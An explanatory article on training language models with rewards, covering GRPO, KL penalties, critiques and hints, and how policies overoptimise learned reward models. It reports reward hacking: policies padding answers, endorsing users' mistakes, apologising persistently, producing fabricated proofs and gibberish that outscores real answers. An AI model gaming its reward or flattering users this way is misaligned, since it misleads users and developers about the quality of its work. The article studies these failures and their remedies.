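# Critiques and Hints as Training Signals for Language-Model Reasoning, and the Exploitation of Learned Reward Models

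## How a language model learns to reason from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring the results of its actions and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, first used it widely to make answers more helpful, with scores that stood in for human opinion. They then applied it to reasoning, meaning long written solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and science. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models trained successfully for reasoning in this way, as Lambert (2025) recounts in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

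The score is the only signal in this process that separates good work from bad, which causes two problems. If the score is flawed, a model can learn to raise it without doing better work. And on a very hard problem, every attempt may score zero, so the model learns nothing. Researchers have responded by repairing the scores, replacing them with checks of the final answer, and supplementing them with written critiques of failed attempts or hints before new ones.

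### From a score to a changed model

One problem in Lambert's textbook is to find the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, and they add up to 77. Any current model gets this right at once, so this example uses a hypothetical small model that gets it right one time in four and otherwise tends to count 1 as a prime, which gives 78.

The usual name for the model under training is the policy, because in mathematical terms it is a rule that gives every possible response a probability. It writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random according to those probabilities, so the same problem yields different solutions on different tries. One complete response sampled in this way is a rollout. Once a rollout has its score, the training program adjusts the policy's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour:

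change in parameters ∝ advantage × (direction that makes this rollout more probable)

The advantage measures how much better the rollout scored than a baseline, such as the average score of other attempts. A positive advantage makes the rollout more probable, a negative one less probable, and an advantage of zero changes nothing.

In the simplest arrangement, the whole rollout has a single advantage, which applies equally to every token. If a solution ends at the correct answer, 77, both the sentence "1 is not a prime" and any idle remark next to it become more probable. Idle remarks appear in good and bad solutions alike, so over many rollouts their gains and losses roughly cancel, while the sentence about 1 keeps gaining. This works only if the policy sometimes produces the useful sentence without help, because if every rollout counts 1 as a prime, there is no rollout without that mistake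 to reward.

### Scores learned from people's choices

Many tasks, such as explaining something or giving advice, have no answer key. For these tasks, developers show a person two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, on thousands of these choices. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r, for a prompt and response.

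The link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers response A to response B as

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difference between two rewards is thus the log odds that a person will prefer one response to the other, as Ouyang and colleagues write in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. If the reward model gives 2.0 to a correct solution ending in 77 and 1.0 to an incorrect one ending in 78, the difference is 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the model predicts that about 73 people in 100 would pick the correct solution.

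Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair the quantity to minimise is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss on this pair is 0.31 if the person chose 77 and 1.31 if the person chose 78. In the second case, the fitting procedure moves the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged. A reward of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself, and it is not the probability that the answer is right.

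The reward model reflects what people chose. Suppose the solution ending in 78 is set out in tidy steps and closes with a confident "double-checked", while its rival is just the number 77. A hurried rater may well pick the tidy one, and a reward model trained on enough choices like that will give higher scores for tidiness and confidence. The proxy reward, which is the score that training maximises, then differs from the true reward, which is the quality that the score is meant to measure.

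Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward unchanged or lower it. A policy that added "double-checked" to every sum, right or wrong, would be doing this. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute it to the compression of many qualities into a single score. Very different responses can then earn the same score, and some of them are easier to produce than good work. Overoptimisation is a related term for the point in training past which a higher proxy reward goes with a lower true reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the true score rising and then falling.

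### What the KL penalty does

The standard guard against this is a charge for moving away from the starting point. Training with a reward model seldom maximises the reward alone. It maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the log-probability of a rollout under the policy minus its log-probability under the starting model, averaged over the policy's rollouts. It is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every rollout, and β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

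The reward model is trained on raters' comparisons, so its scores are most trustworthy on text like the text they compared. The distance penalty keeps the policy's output close to that text. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) states this purpose explicitly. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token for the same reason, to limit overoptimisation.

Lambert derives the optimal policy for this objective. It multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose that in the prime problem 77 earns a reward of 1, any other answer earns 0, and the starting success rate is 25%. The optimal policy then answers correctly 48% of the time at β = 1, 71% at β = 0.5, and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1. Whatever β is, two responses with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other, and a response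 with a starting probability of zero stays at zero.

A weakness of the penalty is that it applies at the same rate to real gains and to gains from exploiting the reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, which used a large reward model in place of human judgement, the true score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty, so the penalty worked much like stopping training earlier. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

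The penalty has been shrinking in reasoning training. DeepSeek set β to 0.04 in early 2024 and to 0.001 for the R1 models a year later. For R1 it also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty no longer tied the model to a fixed starting point. Several other groups dropped the penalty. Lambert attributes the change to longer runs and to rewards that are harder to overoptimise because they no longer come from a reward model.

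### Checks, judges, critiques and hints

A few lines of code can grade a response to the prime problem without a model of anyone's preferences. The code pulls out the final number, compares it with 77, and returns 1 or 0. A reward given by checking the result is called a verifiable reward. For a program, the check runs a set of software tests. A proof or an essay may have no such check, and developers may then use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade a response or to compare two.

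A reward that checks only the final answer ignores the reasoning that led to it. A rollout could wrongly count 1 as a prime, make a mistake in the addition, and reach the correct answer, 77, by luck. It would receive the full reward, and the training step would make the false statement about 1 more probable, along with the rest of the rollout. A process reward scores the reasoning steps as well as the final answer, so it could mark the list of primes wrong and reduce the rollout's reward. In practice, the step scores usually come from another trained model, which again raises the question of how far to trust a learned score.

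All of these signals are numbers, whereas critiques and hints are text. A critique is written feedback on whether, where or why a particular attempt is wrong. A hint is help added to the problem before an attempt, such as a strategy, a sub-result or the start of a solution. For example, a rollout might read, "The primes below 20 are 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. Their sum is 78."

| | Content | Where it enters |
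|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | After the attempt, as a number in the parameter update |
| Critique | "The list begins with 1, which is not a prime: a prime has exactly two divisors. The other eight numbers and the addition are correct." | After the attempt, as text that the policy can read before it tries again |
| Hint | "Before adding, check every number on your list against the definition of a prime." | With the problem, before a fresh attempt |

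A refinement is a second attempt written after reading a critique. The critique in the table would be useless for a rollout that left out 1 but counted 9 as a prime and answered 86, but the hint would still help.

The distinction between critiques and hints is less clear in practice. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a model to read one of the policy's failed attempts and then write a hint, so its hints respond to actual errors as critiques do. They are still hints because the policy receives them as part of the problem before it makes a new attempt.

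Hints also differ in how much of the solution they give away. Xia and colleagues contrast "try factoring the left-hand side" with a hint that writes out the factors of x² − 5x + 6. For the primes, the equivalent of the fuller hint would be "there are eight of them and the first is 2". This would produce more correct rollouts, but Xia and colleagues think success that depends so heavily on the hint is unlikely to carry over to the problem without it.

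### Eight attempts at one problem

The advantage needs a baseline. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, gets one by training a further model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. That costs a great deal of memory and computation. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek removed the extra model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The method samples a group of rollouts for the same problem and compares each one with the rest:

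advantage of rollout i = (reward of rollout i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the small model tries the prime sum eight times, and two of the rollouts end in the correct answer, 77. The rewards are then two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 2/8 = 0.25. When each reward is 0 or 1 and k of G rollouts are correct, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which here is √12/8, or about 0.433.

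- Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73.
- Each wrong rollout has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

The eight advantages sum to zero, and each of the rare successes has an advantage three times as large in magnitude as that of each failure. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for right-or-wrong rewards the GRPO update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times a contrast between the average correct rollout and the average wrong one. The proof covers the first step on fresh rollouts and sets the KL penalty aside. In a group of eight, the multiplier is highest with four correct rollouts, at 0.50, and falls to 0.43 with two. With one correct it is still 0.33, two thirds of the maximum, but with none it is zero and the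 group contributes nothing to the update.

### When every attempt fails

In an all-wrong group, every reward is 0, so the mean is 0 and all eight advantages are 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations commonly add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) GRPO therefore treats a solution that listed the primes perfectly and slipped only in the last addition the same as one that added up the even numbers. Only the KL penalty, if there is one, still changes the policy, pulling it back towards where it started.

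An all-correct group gives zero advantages too, but there the policy already solves the problem. What training needs is a mixed group. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, all G succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a mixed group is

s(p;G) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

At p = 0.5 and G = 8, this is 1 − 2/256, or about 0.99. At p = 0.01, all eight fail with probability 0.99^8 ≈ 0.92, so it falls to about 0.08.

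| Success rate per rollout, p | Chance of a mixed group, G = 8 | Chance of a mixed group, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | above 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

More rollouts raise the chance of a mixed group. When p is very small, this chance is roughly G × p, so doubling the group size roughly doubles both the chance and the compute required. At a success rate of one in a hundred, 69 rollouts give an even chance of a mixed group. If p = 0, no number of rollouts will produce one.

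Bay and Yearick estimated how often real problems yield no training signal, using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, each with the success rate of the small open model Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts. On a given pass, 44% of the problems would yield no signal with groups of eight attempts, and 17% with groups of 64, counting all-correct groups as well as all-wrong ones. The model failed all 64 attempts on only 4.0% of the problems and solved 7.2% every time. Big-Math is a broad collection, and a set chosen to be hard for the model would contain many more problems that it never solves.

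A common remedy is to remove such problems. Lambert lists several training teams that first test the starting model and keep only the problems it solves, for example, 20% to 80% of the time. This saves computation but also removes the hardest problems from training. Xia and colleagues object that the questions that matter most for extending a model's ability often yield no signal.

### Whether one number per attempt is enough

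*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) presents numerical rewards as enough to teach a model to reason, provided they are accurate. DeepSeek trained the models on mathematics, programming and logic with little more than a score for correctness and a score for format. It kept learned reward models out of that part of the training because it had seen policies exploit them in large runs. On this view, each score carries little information, but scores are easy to compute and a long run collects a great many. However, much of what people want from a language model has no answer key. DeepSeek went back to reward models for general requests, and other researchers have worked on making learned scores harder to exploit.

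Written feedback can give a model more information than a right-or-wrong verdict, which holds at most one bit. On a problem that the policy solves one time in a hundred, the verdict holds about 0.08 of a bit on average. It is also the only feedback on a solution, which could run to 32,768 tokens in the early part of DeepSeek's training. The critique in the table above, by contrast, locates the error and gives the rule that it breaks. Some methods therefore train on critiques, among them Critique-GRPO, which learns from first attempts and refinements together. Others place hints before the problem so that a group of attempts that would all have been wrong includes some correct ones, and the policy can learn from the difference in their ordinary rewards.

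Training with critiques or hints is less safe than training with a plain check. The critic is often a language model itself, and if it mistakenly treated 1 as prime, it would send correct solutions back for correction. Critiques and hints are also privileged information, meaning that the model has them in training but not when people use it. A policy that answers 77 only when reminded of the definition of a prime may answer 78 again without the reminder.

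## How models exploit rewards learned from preferences

Developers still train policies on learned scores for open-ended tasks, as in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026). The standard objection is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Here, the law implies that a policy optimized hard enough for a learned reward will exploit the reward model's mistakes.

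A reward model can be exploited even if its mistakes are rare. Suppose it scores 999 of 1,000 responses correctly on a scale from 0 to 10, but gives the last one a 12 when it deserves a 0. Its average error is only 0.012 points, and it almost always picks the better of two random responses. But choosing the highest-scoring response of the thousand always selects the worthless one. Training also searches for high-scoring responses, and makes them more probable whether or not they deserve their scores.

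Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, trivial cases aside, a proxy reward can be hacked unless it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward (recounted in Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, 2026). A reward model fitted to a limited set of human choices is very unlikely to meet that condition. The theorem does not establish how much optimisation it takes to do harm, or how much harm results.

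### Where the errors come from

A reward model can go wrong because it was trained on too few comparisons, because the comparisons favour the wrong qualities, or because the policy now writes text unlike any in the comparisons. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind fixes only the first problem.

A preference dataset covers only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, while a dataset might hold a few hundred thousand comparisons. Suppose that in every recorded pair about prime sums, the correct solution also happened to be the tidier one. A reward model that scored tidiness would then fit the data as well as one that scored correctness, and the two would differ only on responses that nobody had compared.

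Surface features can mislead a reward model even when data are plentiful. In an example from Gao and colleagues, informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to score length, and a policy can then add length without adding information. Raters' habits have a similar effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces how a systematic shift in raters' choices enters the fitted reward and then changes the trained policy's odds of giving one response over another.

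A slight bias among raters can have a large effect on a model's answers. Suppose raters pick the tidier of two equally good answers 55 times in 100. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward difference of ln(55/45), or about 0.20. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the tidy answer by e^(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4, so even odds become 88 to 12. More comparisons by the same raters would estimate the reward difference more precisely but wouldn't remove it. In practice, the size of the shift also depends on how the reward treats tidiness across all possible responses, so researchers have to measure it.

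The best-documented exploits involve length and agreement with the user. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, raters often take length as a sign of thoroughness and favour answers that affirm their own views. Models trained on rewards learned from these preferences therefore pad their answers with repetition and formatting, and endorse users' mistakes.

The remaining source of error is drift. The policy changes at every training step while the reward model usually stays fixed, so the reward model's approximations get worse as training goes on, as Huang, Xia and colleagues explain in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026). For example, if longer answers were better at every length that raters saw, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond that range. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers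 to questions that called for short ones.

Wang and colleagues combine these problems in the proxy compression hypothesis, which names three forces. Compression reduces many qualities to a single score. Amplification occurs as training pushes the policy towards whatever earns a high score most easily. Co-adaptation occurs when developers retrain the evaluator alongside the policy and the two develop the same blind spots.

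The hypothesis is a useful way to sort cases, but compression alone does not explain why quality would fall. Suppose a model writes a sound proof 1% of the time, a fabricated one 20% of the time and an obvious failure otherwise, and that both kinds of proof earn the full reward. Strong optimisation would remove nearly all the failures but keep the ratio of sound to fabricated proofs at 1 to 20, so about 5% of responses would be sound proofs and 95% fabricated ones. Sound proofs would still be nearly five times as common as before. For them to become rarer, the reward model has to score some bad responses above good ones, and the policy has to find those bad responses. How soon that happens is an empirical question.

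### The gold reward model experiment

Measuring the true reward with human raters would take a great many judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a model instead. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and defined its score as the true reward, or "gold" score. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

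They optimised with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n also moves the distribution of responses away from its starting point, by a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.8 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) for the best of 16, and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

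In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With distance defined as d = √KL, and the starting policy's score set to zero, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

Here a determines the early gain and b determines how fast it shrinks. Each method has its own values of a and b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

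Setting a = 1 and b = 0.5 shows the shape of the reinforcement learning curve. These constants are illustrative and do not come from the experiment.

| d | KL = d² (nats) | R(d) = d(1 − 0.5 ln d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 4.0 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6.0 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 9.0 | 81 | −0.89 |

The slope of the curve is 0.5 − 0.5 ln d, which is zero at d = e, or about 2.7, where the KL is about 7.4. The score returns to zero when ln d = 2, at d = e², or about 7.4, and beyond that the policy is worse than before training. The top of the curve is fairly flat, so stopping at a KL of 4 or 16 instead of 7.4 loses less than a tenth of the best possible gain. The proxy score keeps climbing roughly in proportion to d, so it can't be used to detect the decline.

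Larger reward models did better. For reinforcement learning, the same coefficient a fit the results for reward models of every size, while the coefficient b fell smoothly as reward model size increased. In the illustrative curve, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises it by about a third.

More preference data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Going through the same data four times instead of once did not change the gold score, while four times as much fresh data improved it substantially. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher gold score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

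Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a given KL does not mean the same amount of optimisation in both. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL without measurably raising the gold score, which widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues therefore left the penalty out of their other runs.

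Penalties other than KL may work better. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), which studies robot planners that exploit learned preference rewards, cites a proof that a penalty based on chi-squared divergence gives guarantees that a KL penalty cannot. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between each response's new and old probabilities, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. A response that has become a million times more probable therefore counts as about 14 in the KL average and as a million in the chi-squared average.

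If the proxy were simply the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimisation would partly select for noise that happens to raise the proxy score. The gold score would then rise more slowly than the proxy, but it would never fall. For example, if the noise varied as much as the gold score, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of gold score on average. Because the gold score did fall, Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to drift into text where the proxy no longer tracks the gold score.

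The experiment leaves out labeling errors. The gold model's labels were correct by definition, whereas a human rater may choose a response that only looks right. Training on human labels can therefore go wrong even if the proxy predicts those labels perfectly.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data, so they had no rule for how far a policy could safely move with a given number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues derived such a rule in September 2026. Their model assumes a large set of possible responses whose true rewards are drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of these responses is suitable.

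A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about the others, so choosing among those gains nothing on average. The most that a policy can do is to pick the best of the 2pM, and the expected maximum of N normal draws grows only about as fast as σ√(2 ln N). Separately, a policy that stays within a KL divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K). Together these limits give

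gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

If we take p = 1 for illustration, the ceiling is 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by little more than a third. The amount of KL worth using rises from about 7 nats to about 13, or roughly 0.7 nats for each doubling of the data. Using less misses some possible gain, and using more risks overoptimisation. The rule gives a rate of growth more than an exact limit, since nobody knows p for a real dataset and the proven upper and lower bounds differ by a constant factor.

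The theory explains why the true reward can stop rising during optimisation, but not why it can fall. The proxy in the proof scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons, so a response outside the data gets the average. Optimising this proxy can stall, but it cannot reduce the expected true reward. Real reward models, however, give unfamiliar text definite scores, some of them far too high.

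Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, against 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. √(log M) did better in tests on the two larger proxies.

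More data therefore brings steeply diminishing returns, whichever logarithmic formula is right. The evidence that the KL budget should follow the same rule is weaker. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and reweighted responses already sampled, but did not train a policy by reinforcement learning. Selecting the best of 8,192 responses gives a KL divergence of only about 8 nats from the starting policy.

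### Equal accuracy, different scores

Both sets of scaling curves relate a reward model's behavior to its size and data. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Helping or Herding?* that chance, which the curves leave out, also has a large effect. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: helpful dialogue, summaries of Reddit posts, and summaries that stay faithful to a news article.

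The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out examples like those in training, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. They differed much more when picking the best of 16 new responses. At every model size, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses more than half the time for dialogue and Reddit summaries. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more often. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially under a weak KL penalty.

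This is called underspecification, which means that the training data and the usual accuracy test do not determine how a model behaves on new kinds of input. A developer therefore cannot tell from accuracy on held-out comparisons which of the 25 reward models is safe to optimise.

One way to reduce this exploitation is to use several reward models at once. If each overrates different responses, combining their scores should cancel many of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models and found that they helped, particularly when the members had different pretraining seeds. With the largest reward models and best-of-n sampling, the chosen Reddit summaries beat those of the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with ensembles whose members shared a pretraining seed, and 90% with ensembles whose members had different seeds.

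Reinforcement learning, which moved the policies further, still produced overoptimisation. The score from a larger reward model fell while the training objective rose, most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles from different pretraining seeds. Evaluation with a separate language model as a judge revealed more of these declines. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models being tested, so it probably shared some of their errors.

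Ensembles are limited by the errors their members share. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post. In the news task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong. Every member of the ensemble gave these changes high scores.

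Disagreement between reward models reveals where the data left the reward undetermined, but it does not reveal a feature that they all learned from the same data. This problem gets worse as optimisation moves the policy far from the training data. Earlier research found that ensembles estimate their uncertainty well for borderline cases but are overconfident in that distant region.

### Meaningless text and apologies

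Reward models have since become larger and scored better on benchmarks, but they remain exploitable. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for text that a reward model would score highly but a person would immediately recognize as meaningless. One of their targets was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. This model gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.5, while the meaningless text averaged 33.6 in one series of attacks and 43.8 in another. In the first series, 97.6% of the texts outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt, and in the second all 800 did. A second reward model, built on a different language model, was almost as easy to fool.

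Random text scored an average of −3.4 on the first reward model and never beat GPT-5's answers. So the reward model gives most nonsense low scores, and its failures are rare patterns that a search guided by those scores can find. The overrated response in the example of the thousand is a small case of the same problem, which explains how a reward model can lead a benchmark and still be unsafe to optimise.

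Zhang and colleagues were trying to break the reward model, and they searched without a KL penalty. An ordinary policy starts from fluent text, and a KL penalty strongly discourages it from drifting into gibberish. Their result therefore shows how large the reward model's errors can be, but gives little evidence of how often normal training will encounter them.

Failures in normal training tend to look more harmless. Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy began to apologise persistently, its reward rose, and the training run collapsed. Raters may well have liked apologies in responses where they were appropriate, but the policy could raise its reward by adding one to any response. This is a single case, reported without figures, so it cannot show how common such failures are.

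### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

One might hope to avoid the problem by not training a reward model at all. Direct alignment methods fit the policy straight to people's choices. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO. It takes the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

r = β × log(policy's probability / starting probability) + a constant for each prompt.

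The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. Substituting this expression into the usual reward-model loss gives a loss that depends on the policy alone. Training then requires no sampled rollouts or separate reward model, but the policy contains an implicit reward model trained on the same limited choices.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that overoptimisation still occurs with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each method. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL increased, the models' win rate rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted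 this pattern well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. With loose KL limits, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse.

The cause differs somewhat from that in reinforcement learning, where a policy samples new text and a reward model misjudges it. In direct alignment, the policy never samples during training, but the loss does not specify how probable unrated responses should be. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three possible responses. One rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. The DPO loss is lowest when A and B are equally probable, which is true of a policy that gives each a probability of one half and also of a policy that always answers C. In a small simulated task, all three methods shifted probability towards sequences outside the training data.

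Performance declined less in larger models and in those trained with a different loss, IPO. The model with 1 billion parameters deteriorated almost at once, whereas the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse, so the models also exploited features other than length.

The decline is also hard to notice during training. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in predicting people's choices was clearly related to summary quality. A developer would have to judge newly generated outputs to tell that a run had passed its best point.

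## The case for repairing the learned reward

Developers keep using learned rewards despite these failures because many tasks have no answer key, and paying people to judge every rollout would cost too much. Developers can collect people's choices once, train a reward model on them, and then use it to score any number of rollouts. The scores are also informative, which is why the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments rose before it fell.

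The early gain from optimising a learned reward can be large. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, and used a larger reward model to compare its summaries with human-written ones. With the same learned reward throughout training, the model's win rate rose from 15.7% to a peak of 55.8%, then fell to 21.0% by the end. Supporters of repair argue that better reward models and gentler optimisation can keep most of the gain and prevent the collapse.

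### Why accuracy is not enough

Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that high accuracy does not guarantee fast learning. Training also needs reward variance, meaning that scores must differ across the responses the policy writes.

Suppose there are five possible responses to a prompt, A to E, from worst to best. Two reward models rank them correctly, so both are perfectly accurate, but one spaces its scores evenly and the other bunches four of them together. Policy 1 writes A, B, C and D equally often and almost never writes E. Policy 2 writes A half the time and E the other half.

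| | A | B | C | D | E | Variance for policy 1 | Variance for policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even scores | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Bunched scores | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 0.25 |

In the simplest mathematical model of a policy, each response has its own adjustable parameter, which is updated by the response's probability times the gap between its score and the average score. For policy 1 and response D, the even scores give an update of 0.25 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.075. The bunched scores give 0.25 × (0.04 − 0.025), or about 0.004, so learning starts 20 times more slowly. For policy 2, the bunched scores give the slightly larger update. A reward model that suits one policy can therefore fail another, even though it ranks the responses the same way for both.

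Razin and colleagues proved a general version for language models, in which the time needed to raise the average reward, proxy or true, by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long. Low variance makes the update small and limits how quickly later updates can grow. For the simplified policies with one parameter per response, they also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that misranks almost every pair can be fast if it scores one good response far above the rest.

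They tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using another reward model's scores as the gold standard. They trained with RLOO, which resembles GRPO but does not divide by the group's standard deviation. They compared five ordinary reward models with a perfectly accurate, low-variance one, made by dividing the gold scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts. The ordinary models ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly and had three to six times the variance of the accurate one.

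The perfectly accurate model raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on an ordinary reward model even raised the gold score more than training on the gold score itself. In longer runs, however, the gold score levelled off sooner under the ordinary models and sometimes fell. An average of variance and accuracy best predicted the gain after one pass, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.83 for variance alone. These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which the experimenters built to separate the two properties.

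Multiplying every score by a constant would raise the variance, but when Razin and colleagues tried this in preliminary runs, the pattern did not change. When variance is low, an update estimated from a few rollouts is mostly noise, and larger scores amplify that noise along with the signal. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which would undo the particular shrinkage in their experiment, but the division enlarges small errors in the scores as much as small differences in quality.

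They also trained several policies against four public reward models, and the best reward model depended on the policy. The one with the lowest benchmark score produced the highest reward variance for every policy and the fastest rise in proxy reward, but because it was inaccurate, the gold score did not rise to match. A developer therefore has to test a reward model on responses from the policy it will train, checking both how well it ranks them and how far apart it scores them.

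### Discounting fragile updates

Ono and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and alter how the policy learns from it. If the reward model wrongly scores a bad response above the group average, that response gets a positive advantage and the policy learns to produce it more often. Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily the sign of each response's advantage could flip and gives less weight to responses whose sign could flip easily.

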